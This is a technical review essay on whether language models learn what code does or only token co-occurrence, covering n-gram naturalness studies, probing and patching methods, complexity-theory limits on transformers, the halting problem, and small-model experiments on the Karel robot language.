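# Do language models learn what code does, or only which tokens occur together?

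## What a program means, and why its text can be predicted without knowing

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Much of that text is source code, and the models now write, complete and repair software. Unlike ordinary prose, code has an exact meaning, because the rules of the programming language determine what happens at each step when a computer runs it, whatever the programmer intended. So researchers can ask fairly precisely whether these models learn what code does or only which pieces of text tend to occur together. The difference matters most when code looks ordinary but behaves unusually, which is also when bugs are hard to spot.

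### One short function and its runs

The function below, in the language Python, counts the items in a list that are at least as large as a limit.

```python
def count_at_least(items, limit):
    count = 0
    for x in items:
        if x >= limit:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

For the list 3, 5, 7 and the limit 5 it returns 2. A computer gets there in eleven steps.

| Step | What runs | x | count |
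|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `count = 0` | – | 0 |
| 2 | the loop takes the first item | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 >= 5 is false, so the next line does not run | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | the loop takes the second item | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 >= 5 is true | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | `count = count + 1` | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | the loop takes the third item | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 >= 5 is true | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | `count = count + 1` | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | the loop finds no more items | 7 | 2 |
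| 11 | `return count` | 7 | 2 |

Each row records a program state, which consists of the values of all variables and the place reached in the program at one moment. The table omits the list and the limit because they never change here. The whole sequence of states is an execution trace. Control flow is the order in which statements run. In this function, the `for` line makes the loop body run three times, and the `if` line determines whether the addition happens each time. The execution semantics of the language are the rules that lead from each state to the next. For instance, under the rule for assignment, `count = count + 1` changes `count` from 0 to 1 and changes no other variable. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses a standard definition from the theory of programming languages, in which the meaning of a program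 is the collection of all its traces, one for every possible input.

Deleting one character changes `>=` ("at least") to `>` ("greater than"). At step 5, 5 is not greater than 5, so the computer skips the addition and ends up returning 1.

With the list 3, 6, 7, the deletion makes no difference, because both versions return 2 and pass through the same values on the way. A model that answers 2 may have followed the comparison exactly, confused the two operators, or guessed a small number. One correct answer therefore proves very little, including on benchmarks that score models on what a piece of code returns. To tell the two programs apart, the input has to sit on a decision boundary, the point at which a small change in a value or operator changes which statements run. Here that means the list must contain an item equal to the limit, 5. Such inputs are rare unless someone picks them on purpose.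 Three whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99 include a 5 only about 3 percent of the time.

### How far counting goes

Before training, developers cut text into tokens, short pieces such as `return`, `>=` or part of a longer name. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Basic training consists only of repeating this process over trillions of tokens, without running any of the code.

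The crudest way to make such forecasts is to count. An n-gram model takes the last n − 1 tokens, finds every place in its training text where the same tokens occur in the same order, and tallies what followed. For n = 4:

p(d | a b c) = count(a b c d) / count(a b c)

A model like this has no variables and no states. It still does well on code, because programmers repeat themselves. Most of them, on seeing `for (i = 0; i < 10`, can supply `; i++) {` without a thought. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured how common this is. They trained n-gram models on ten Java projects and on C programs from the Ubuntu operating system, with the comments removed, and compared the results with two standard collections of English. Their yardstick was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token over a text of N tokens:

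H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

A score of 1 bit means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and 3 bits means a choice among eight. English scored near 10 bits when the model counted single tokens, and only a little below 8 with the longest contexts. Java levelled off with contexts of two or three preceding tokens, and in some cases fell below 2 bits. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the usual gap between Java and English at 3 to 4 bits, which makes code 8 to 16 times more predictable.

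Java's strict grammar and frequent semicolons explain only part of this predictability. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every project was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's, though all of them shared the same grammar. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tested the role of grammar more directly. They deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and the corresponding small grammatical words from the English. In a separate test, they gave the models full parse trees for both languages. Java remained more repetitive than English in both tests. They suspect that programmers stick to familiar phrasing because code is hard to read and write. Their data are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it.

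Newer measurements separate names from structure. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, trained n-gram models on human-written functions from more than 34,000 GitHub repositories. The human code scored 5.06 bits per token in Python, 4.33 in Java and 4.61 in C. These figures are well above the lowest ones from 2012, probably in part because mixing so many repositories makes the habits of any single project less useful for prediction. They then replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder for its grammatical role, and kept the keywords, operators and brackets. Given the nine preceding tokens, the average uncertainty about the next one fell to roughly 0.95 bits in human Python and 0.85 in C, less than the one bit in a coin toss. Most of the uncertainty in code therefore seems to come from the names people choose.

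Counting also works better with more text. Liu and Min (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a counter over five trillion tokens that looks up the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in its collection. It predicts the next token correctly 47 percent of the time on general text, not just code. Neural models predict much better than counters, but their accuracy also varies with the code. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, ran 18 neural models over 2,254 files in 14 programming languages. Java was among the most predictable languages, and Shell, a language for operating-system commands, was the least predictable for all 18 models.

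All these scores are averages, and an average can hide an error in a single token that changes what the program does. The counting function has 28 tokens, counting each name and operator as one and leaving out line breaks and indentation. A predictor that gets 27 of them right but writes `>` instead of `>=` is 96 percent accurate and has produced a different program.

Text statistics do carry some information about correctness. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reports that, in ten Java projects, a language model tended to assign lower probability to code with bugs than to other code. A model could therefore flag a bug merely because it looks odd, though a `>` in a counting loop doesn't look odd even when it is wrong.

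Names offer another shortcut. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels: the structure, which determines behaviour, and the names, which tell human readers what the author intended. The name `count_at_least` reveals the rule, so a model could combine it with the list 3, 5, 7 and answer 2 without using the comparison. If someone changed the operator but not the name, the model would still answer 2, which would then be wrong.

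### Ways of looking past the answer

A model can reach a right answer through a shortcut, so many researchers examine what happens inside it as it produces the answer. The model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for every token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Researchers must choose which hidden states to read. According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), common choices are the state at the last token, which can draw on everything before it, and an average over the tokens of the model's response.

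Researchers read hidden states by training a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the vector as input and outputs some property, such as the value of `count` after the second item. If the probe succeeds on programs it was not trained on, the hidden states contain the information in some form. But they might contain only a record of the program's text, from which the probe itself has learned to calculate the value. Even if the hidden states do contain the value, the model may not use it.

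Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal state to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a hidden state (or the output of one component) from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Suppose they copy a state from a run in which `count` ends at 2 into one in which it ends at 1. If the model now answers 2 instead of 1, that state helps cause the answer.

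Chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, such as "x is 5, which is at least 5, so count becomes 1". Reading it requires no access to the network's internals. Each step becomes input for the next, so the written text stores the program state. A model may work through a long program run correctly this way and still fail to produce the result without writing the steps.

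### What the rival positions predict

One pure position is that models of code have only surface statistics, meaning regularities in which tokens occur together that a model can use without knowing what the code does. Jin and Rinard, who set out to test this hypothesis, link it to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that text alone cannot teach meaning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes and rejects a general version, in which a language model is a vast n-gram counter, perhaps with some more complicated rules of thumb. If the position is right, models should do well where code resembles their training text and badly where the resemblance is misleading. Renaming variables should make them less accurate. Changing `>=` to `>` should often leave the model's answer at 2. A probe should recover no more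 about `count` than it could calculate from a record of the text.

The opposite position is that a model trained on text learns the execution semantics, so it internally tracks program states and applies the rules to them. Changing names should then not affect its answers. The answer for 3, 5, 7 should drop to 1 when the operator changes, and patching the state that holds `count` should change the output to match. Such a model could still make mistakes, but they should increase with longer runs and harder arithmetic, not with stranger wording.

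A model might also fall somewhere in between, with partial semantics, meaning that it has learned some constructs or properties and missed others. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Troshin and Chirkova, which found that code models encoded grammar and identifiers well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing. If a model has partial semantics, its errors should cluster by construct. For example, it might nearly always get assignments right but often get comparisons at the boundary wrong, whether the code is conventional or unusual.

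Or models might track what code means only when the code is familiar. *Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that models maintain a "soft" notion of program state, which arises from the regularities of ordinary code and breaks down when a program departs from familiar templates. If so, a model should get the same comparison right in a textbook loop and wrong in a contorted one. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests a related prediction by swapping the meanings of operators, and accuracy falls. But a model that had mastered the ordinary rules might also make mistakes when told that `+` now means subtraction, so the drop is stronger evidence against flexible rule-following than against knowledge of the usual language.

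Models may also represent the right values without using them. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a probe recovering the answer from a hidden state and the model's own remaining layers decoding it from there. If a probe can recover the answer but the remaining layers can't decode it, probes should find the correct value even in runs where the model answers wrongly, and patching that state into another run should fail to transfer the answer.

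These positions can all be true of one model, on different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz argue that shallow and deeper mechanisms coexist in the same network, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task. That seems right, and is a reason to distrust any single score for "understanding code".

### Why working software does not settle it

Models now build working software, but Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) caution in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* that programming success alone does not establish which properties of a program a model represents, since the model may exploit names and familiar patterns. Writing code is also a different task from tracing it. To write the counting function from a request for items that are "at least" a limit, a model only needs to turn that stock phrase into `>=`, and does not have to trace the function on any input.

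A model can also find out what a program does by running it. A coding agent is a language model in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle for fixing a bug, in which the agent inspects the code, proposes a patch, runs the tests and revises. It reports an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 published logs of such agents. The feedback includes compiler errors, test results and, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes, specific inputs that crash the program. An agent that has written `>` can see a test on 3, 5, 7 fail, try `>=`, and succeed without having traced the loop.

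Trial and error probably doesn't explain all of the agents' success. On 200 real bug-fixing tasks, Lin and colleagues also told agents not to run the project's code or tests, and left out the software the project needs to run. On average, two commercial agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, fixed only 1.25 percentage points fewer bugs than when they could run code freely, a difference within statistical noise. One agent still ran a few tests; when the researchers blocked its test commands, it solved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67. So these agents could often write a correct fix without seeing it run. They may have traced the code, relied on the bug report, or drawn on thousands of similar fixes in their training text. The patches from the two conditions were identical in 24 percent of cases for one agent and 1 percent for the other, which is evidence against rote recitation but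 not against a looser familiarity with similar fixes. Of the repairs that failed, between 81 and 100 percent had passed the tests the agent chose to run, because those tests missed the case where the repair fails, as the list 3, 6, 7 does.

Developers of some coding models have also added reinforcement learning on executed tests, in which the model attempts a repair and gets a reward if the repair passes a test. *SWE-RM* (2025) names Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among these models. Because they have learned from more than text prediction, their successes are weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. The reward also doesn't favour a repair reached by tracing the code over one that works through a lucky resemblance, since every repair that passes the test gets the same reward.

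## Theory: what program text can teach and what a transformer can compute

Some theorists ask whether any learner, however powerful, could work out what code does from program text alone. Others assume the rules of the language are known and ask whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can apply them throughout a long program execution. The answers are independent. For example, a model might have learned exactly what assignment does and still get a variable's value wrong after a thousand assignments.

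### Code without its outputs

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough to teach meaning is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine training a language model of any kind, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model receives only source code, with no compiler (the software that turns Java into something a computer can run) and no sample inputs with their outputs. Then someone asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller think it would be unfair to expect a correct answer, because source code alone contains no information about how to turn it into outputs. They argue that models trained only on human language are in the same position.

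The counting function uses `>=`. From code alone, a learner can find out that this symbol stands between two expressions, that it often follows `if`, and which names tend to appear beside it. Little of this settles whether it means "at least" or "greater than", but some of it may help, because programmers choose operators for what they do. If `>=` meant "greater than", people would write many of their loops differently, and the text would have different statistics. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone how far a learner would get with such faint clues.

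Bender and Koller themselves raise a stronger counterpoint: real code includes unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that checks whether other code behaves as intended, often with an assertion, a line that stops the program with an error if some condition is false. The line `assert count_at_least([3, 5, 7], 5) == 2` is ordinary source code, yet it contains an input and the matching output. Programmers mostly keep assertions that pass, and this one passes only if `>=` means "at least". In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) give a simpler example, `x = 3; assert x == 3`, from which a learner could begin to work out variable assignment. They then ask whether an unlimited supply of assertions would be enough.

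### What assertions can reveal

The learner in their proof is much better off than a language model. It doesn't have to wait for a useful test to turn up in its training text, because it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly. The learner submits two expressions, e and e′, together with a context, meaning the code before and after them. It receives

A(e, e′ | context) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in that context, and 0 otherwise.

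After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, with no access to the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. The learner has emulated the meaning of the language if and only if the second program decides correctly for every pair of valid expressions in every context.

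Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible for any language in which an expression has the same value everywhere it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the given expression, and records the position of the first match. Since `2+2` and `3+1` have the same first match, the learner records the same position for both. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

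Ordinary programs break the condition at once. The variable `count` is 0 at one point in the counting function and 2 at another, and even `x = 2; x + 6` contains an expression, `x`, whose value depends on its surroundings. For languages of this wider kind, Merrill and colleagues construct a family in which every learner must fail. Its programs look like this:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M
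print(leq())
```

Each program has a specific number in place of `n`. The value of `M` is fixed throughout a language and can be any whole number or infinity, but the learner does not know it in advance. To emulate the language, the learner must determine when `leq()` equals `True`.

Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 500 and 1,000, and the oracle confirms each time that the two are equal. The oracle would give these answers if M were infinite, but also if M were 1,001, in which case `leq()` turns false at n = 1,001. For any finite set of questions, some finite M gives the same answers as an infinite M, so the learner forms the same representations for two different languages and is wrong about at least one of them.

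The proof is correct, but its conclusion applies less to Python than it might seem to. A person limited to the same questions would fail too, though anyone who knew M could run every program in the family. The difficulty also depends on `n` having no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote that, with a known maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million. Their definition allows no errors, though people who know a language make many. Under a more tolerant definition, which they leave to future work, a learner that was correct for values up to a billion would presumably count as knowing the language.

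Python's actual operators have short, fixed definitions, and a sensible learner would think it unlikely that `<` behaves differently above some enormous number. A smaller problem does carry over, because tests that pass on one side of a boundary don't show exactly where the boundary is, just as a test on the list 3, 6, 7 cannot distinguish `>=` from `>`.

### Training text as it really is

Nobody trains a language model on source code alone, the case Bender and Koller describe. The usual collections also contain tutorials that show an expression with its result on the next line, bug reports that quote a command and the error it caused, console logs, and textbooks with loops worked through by hand. In the construction by Merrill and colleagues, one sentence of documentation giving the value of M would end the search. Researchers who train small models from scratch often include outputs. For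 instance, Jin and Rinard paired their grid-world programs with examples of starting and final grids.

A tutorial's explanation that `>=` means "greater than or equal to" only helps a learner that understands English, and Bender and Koller deny that text alone can teach English. This objection is fair for words like "dog", which refer to things outside the text, but it seems weaker for code, where one can usually write down a function's result. To predict that `count_at_least` returns 2, a learner has to connect some symbols with other symbols, and printed outputs show that connection directly.

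The question is unsettled even for human language. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) wrote that scepticism about future models might be premature. They thought it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why the models couldn't.

The theory doesn't rule out language models learning what code does, but it gives little indication of how much they will learn. How often training text demonstrates a behavior probably matters a great deal. Training text must show the result of adding two small numbers very often, but few tutorials cover what happens when a loop limit exactly equals the length of a list. A model that learned semantics mainly from such demonstrations would plausibly be reliable on common operations and unreliable on edge cases.

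### A fixed number of layers

Even if a model has learned all the rules, it still has to apply them, and the design of a transformer restricts how it can do so. The network processes all its input tokens in parallel. In each layer, the hidden state for a token can draw on the previous layer's states for that token and all earlier tokens. Information moves only up through the layers until the model writes a token and starts again with that token added to the input.

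A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of work before it writes the next token, whether the program has ten lines or ten thousand. A longer program increases the work in each round but not the number of rounds. An interpreter, the software that runs languages such as Python, can instead take as many steps as the program requires.

Variable swaps show why this could matter.

```python
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
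a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
a, b = b, a
```

| After this line | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a, b, c = 1, 2, 3` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `a, b = b, a` | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `b, c = c, b` | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `a, b = b, a` | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the middle swap comes first instead, the other two cancel out and the program ends with 1, 3, 2. So predicting the result requires knowing the order of the lines as well as how often each one occurs.

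A parallel machine can still work faster than line by line, because two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the variables. It can merge the first line with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in the same round, then merge the results in the next round. Each round halves the number of pieces, so a thousand swaps take about ten rounds. But longer programs need more rounds, and a trained model has a fixed number of layers.

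### Five variables and an open conjecture

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, has names for these two situations. It describes parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates.

- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Merging swaps in pairs fits this description.
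- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The gates can take any number of inputs and test whether at least a given number of them are 1, which makes these circuits good at counting.

In both cases the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that TC0 circuits can compute whatever a fixed-depth transformer computes in a single pass. Their proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, a generous limit for real models.

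A TC0 circuit can handle three variables. Every rearrangement of three items consists of a rotation, which moves everything along by zero, one or two places, and possibly one fixed swap. For each line, the circuit first counts whether an odd or even number of those fixed swaps came before it. It then adds up all the rotations, giving each a plus or minus sign depending on that count. These two rounds of counting replace working through the sequence line by line. Four variables need more rounds, but the same approach works.

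This method fails with five variables. The 120 possible rearrangements of five items form a structure that mathematicians call S5, which doesn't split into layers of counting. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1, because every NC1 problem can be translated into a sequence of rearrangements of five items. A fixed-depth transformer that could track five variables through programs of every length in one pass would therefore show that TC0 and NC1 are the same class. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) uses a version of this task in which each line of Python reassigns all the variables at once to test a model trained on records of program runs.

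Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but as far as the published results show, this was still a conjecture in late November 2026. The date matters because AI systems have recently settled several old questions in the field. That month, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that the proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and that it supplies no technique for separating traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reviewed a series of new results, including lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, but no separation of TC0 and NC1. At this pace, the conjecture may be settled soon. A proof would make the S5 limit unconditional, and a disproof would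 remove this argument for it.

The limit applies to programs that grow without bound, and a model needs few layers to handle long ones. If it used one layer for each round of merging, ten layers would cover about a thousand swaps and twenty would cover about a million. Today's large models have more than twenty layers, so the theorem doesn't explain why one of them loses track after a few dozen reassignments. Training probably never led the network to a method that merges swaps reliably.

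### Writing the steps down

A model can get around the ceiling with a chain of thought. After the first swap, it writes that a is 2, b is 1 and c is 3, then moves on to the next line. Every token it writes starts another pass through all the layers, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the chain. Each step also stays small, because the model only has to find the latest state and apply one line to it. Rahmani likewise observes that traces showing the full state after every command turn one long tracking problem into many local updates.

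Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to a transformer's power in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows linearly, then under a mild assumption about the architecture, a transformer can track S5 and any other system with a fixed, finite set of states. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that conventional computers solve in polynomial time.

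These results concern what some setting of the network's weights could do. A trained model also has to get each step right, which becomes less likely as the run gets longer. If it updates the state correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a thousand steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. Writing down every variable's value at each step also takes a lot of text, since a thousand-line run with five variables produces 5,000 values.

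### Shortcuts that work up to a point

A shallow network can still do surprisingly well without written steps, and Liu, Ash and colleagues studied how in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). An automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. The swapping programs are automata whose states are the possible arrangements of the variables. The obvious way to simulate an automaton is to apply the rule once per symbol. A "shortcut", in the paper, is any solution that needs far fewer layers than the input has symbols.

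The paper proves that every automaton has an exact shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is the general form of the merging method. For many automata, including those that reduce to layers of counting, there is an exact shortcut of constant depth for any chosen input length. The researchers also trained shallow transformers on a range of automata, and these often reached near-perfect accuracy on new sequences of the same kind as the training data.

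A network that gives the right answers in training can fail when the sequences change. Take a program with two variables in which some lines read `a, b = b, a` and the others do nothing. The final state depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A network can add up the swaps in one layer and then determine whether the total is odd. A general rule for oddness is hard for such a network to express, but it can succeed in training by learning the right answer for each total it sees. If all its training programs have 100 lines and each line is a swap with probability one half, more than 99 percent of the totals lie between 35 and 65. A 100-line program with 90 swaps then has an unfamiliar total, and a longer program with 150 swaps has a total outside the training range. A method that tracks the state line by line would handle both, because it only has to flip one state into the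 other at each swap.

Liu, Ash and colleagues observed such failures when they changed the sequence length or the proportion of symbols. The network generalised better when they trained it to output the intermediate states and to attend mainly to recent ones, which pushes it towards the step-by-step solution.

This complicates the choice between surface statistics and semantics. A network that counts swaps has learned something true about what the program does, and for the programs it was trained on, its answers may be the same as an interpreter's. Testing it on held-out programs of the same length and style won't reveal the difference, but longer programs or ones with an unusual mix of lines might. Even then, a failure shows only that the network's method was limited, not that it was merely matching familiar text.

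### What the halting problem does and does not rule out

People sometimes cite the halting problem as a reason language models cannot understand programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then one could write another program that uses H to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist.

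This argument applies to people, compilers and the verification tools that engineers use to check safety-critical software as much as to neural networks that learn from text. Turing showed that no single method can give a correct answer for every program, but this doesn't rule out answering most particular questions. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps, and a predictor may be right about every program that anyone is likely to write.

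Termination is still a good test of understanding, because running the code does not always help. Consider this function:

```python
def f(n):
    while n != 0:
        n = n - 2
```

`f(4)` stops after two passes through the loop. `f(1)` never stops, because it goes from 1 to −1 to −3 and skips zero. Changing `!=` to `>` makes the function stop for every whole number. Running `f(1)` for an hour would show only that it hadn't stopped yet. To be certain that it never stops, someone would have to reason that subtracting 2 from an odd number leaves an odd number, and zero is even.

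*CWM* (2025) introduced a language model trained to predict the program state after each executed line, and tested whether it could tell if a program terminates. The test used C programs from a software-verification competition and a database of termination problems, translated into Python and limited to those whose known answers still held after translation. The model had to judge that a program terminates or else name an input on which it runs forever. When they reasoned at length before answering, both CWM and Qwen3, a model without CWM's training on program states, were right on the first attempt about 94 percent of the time. When they answered directly or after a brief chain of thought, Qwen3 did better than CWM.

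A benchmark with known answers contains only programs that somebody has already managed to analyse. The developers had expected the test to be hard because the halting problem is undecidable, but undecidability only rules out a method that works for every possible program. The 94 percent is still impressive because, as *CWM* points out, no record of a finite run can show that a program never ends, so a model can't have learned the answer simply from such records in its training data. It may have reasoned about the loop conditions, recognised common shapes of endless loop, or been trained on the original C programs, which are public.

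Asking for a proof helps to separate these possibilities. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) describes tests in which models that predicted non-termination also had to justify it with a graph of program states and transitions that a verification tool could check. For `f`, the graph could have a single state, "n is odd", with an arrow leading back to itself. The models were often very good at predicting whether a program would stop, but they frequently failed to produce a valid graph. A valid graph requires the exact condition that keeps the loop running, whereas a model can predict non-termination just because a loop looks as if it might never meet its exit condition. The unfamiliar format may also explain some of the failures.

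## Small models trained to test the question

Companies train large language models on so much text that outsiders can rarely rule out that the training data included a given program or one very like it. When a model correctly predicts what the program returns, it may therefore have either computed the answer or memorized it. To avoid this problem, some researchers train small models from scratch on programs they generate themselves. They know every token the model was trained on and can compute the true program state at every step. They can also save copies of the model during training to find out when an ability appears. However, they have to use very small programming languages.

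### A robot with five commands

Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five commands. `move` takes the robot one space forward unless an obstacle is in the way. `turnLeft` and `turnRight` rotate it, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker where it stands. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random starting grids. Each training example contains the five starting grids, each paired with its final grid, followed by the program, but none of the intermediate grids.

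They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) only to predict the next token of this text. They then gave the model five pairs of starting and final grids from a new program and had it write its own program. The model's program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids, even if it differed from the original. By the end of training, the model succeeded on 92.4 percent of 10,000 tests.

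The model's programs looked normal well before most of them worked. Jin and Rinard divide its training into three phases, which they call babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. In the first half of training, the programs were highly repetitive and about 10 percent of them worked. At one point the model responded to every test with nine `pickMarker` commands. Over the next quarter, its programs became varied and closer in form to the training programs, but the success rate rose only to 25 percent. In the last quarter, the success rate rose to over 90 percent, while the variety hardly changed.

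The model's programs also became shorter, on average, than the ones it had trained on, partly because Jin and Rinard always took the most probable token. Still, if the model were only imitating its training text, we would not expect its programs to become less like that text as they improved.

### Finding the robot in the hidden states

As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its hidden states and averaged them over the layers to get one vector of 1,024 numbers per command. They trained probes to predict three facts from this vector: which way the robot faces, where it is relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Their score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the numbers, scored 63.2 percent at the end of training. Small neural networks scored 79.1 percent with one hidden layer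 and 82.3 percent with two.

The probes predicted the state after the command that the model was about to write. Jin and Rinard also tested predictions one and two commands further ahead, and the largest probe scored 79.2 and 77.3 percent. But the robot's state often stays the same from one command to the next. Someone who knew the current state perfectly and assumed that nothing would change would score 83.9 percent one command ahead, which is better than the probe, and 75.6 percent two ahead, which is slightly worse.

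The final grids in the model's input also reveal where the robot is going. Jin and Rinard therefore blanked them out and fed the model the original programs, command by command. The largest probe's accuracy in predicting the state two commands ahead fell to 53.9 percent, as expected, since nothing in the input determined those commands any more. For the state after the latest command in the input, it still scored 82.5 percent, compared with 85.6 percent in the main experiment. The model had never trained on text without final grids, so this second result is better evidence than the look-ahead figures that it tracks the robot's state after each command.

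Results on short programs suggest that the model did more than remember states from training. Every training program had at least six commands, so the model never saw a final grid from a shorter one. The largest probe still recovered the robot's direction 87 to 89 percent of the time after one to five commands. There was also some sign of memory, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5 percent after five commands to 59.9 percent after six, the first length for which the training text had shown results. Accuracy on position fell from 93.3 percent after one command to 74.9 percent after five, as one would expect if errors accumulate, though position is easier to recover after one command because only one of the five available commands can move the robot.

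### Retraining the probe on the wrong language

The hidden states might still hold only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, with the probe doing the calculation. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis and designed a control to test it.

They changed the meanings of the commands but left the model and its hidden states alone. They reran the model's programs under the new meanings, from the same starting grids, and trained a new probe to predict the resulting states from the old hidden states. If the hidden states hold only a list of commands, the new probe should do about as well as the original, because learning that `turnLeft` means "turn right" is no harder than learning that it means "turn left". If the hidden states already contain the robot's real position, the original probe only has to read it off, while the new one has to convert it and should do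 worse.

Jin and Rinard tried two altered languages. "Flip" swaps the left and right turns. "Adversarial" changes all five commands: `move` turns the robot left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right, and `putMarker` turns it left. The table gives the scores for the current state in percent and the drops in percentage points (calculated before rounding).

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Drop | Adversarial | Drop |
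|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

The new probes did worse every time, but a drop of 1.7 points is small. Without obstacles, a robot with its left and right turns swapped follows the mirror image of its real path, so a probe that can find the real position can find the flipped one by reflection. The flip test is therefore weak, because it would show only a small drop even if the model tracked the robot perfectly. When Jin and Rinard blanked out the final grids, the drop in the flip test for the latest completed state shrank to 0.1 points with the largest probe, while the drop in the adversarial test was still 4.8 points.

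So the case rests mainly on the adversarial language, and the pair later found faults in that too. Jin and Rinard (2024) point out in *Latent Causal Probing* that the marker commands don't affect the robot's position or direction in the original language, but turn the robot in the adversarial one. The new probe therefore had more to track and might have done worse for that reason alone. The final grids in the model's input also came from the original rules, so they could have put information about the original language into the hidden states whether or not the model had learned those rules.

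Their follow-up fixes both problems. They replaced each final grid with a copy of the starting grid, used randomly sampled programs, and rotated the meanings of only the three commands that move or turn the robot. The altered language is therefore the original with its labels shuffled, and is exactly as hard to learn. They prove that with a control this symmetrical, any drop must come at least partly from what the model learned in training. With the largest probe, the drop was about 15 points for program lengths that the training data covered and about 7 points for other lengths. Accuracy was modest, at roughly 51 and 58 percent. When they swapped only left and right, the drop was around zero.

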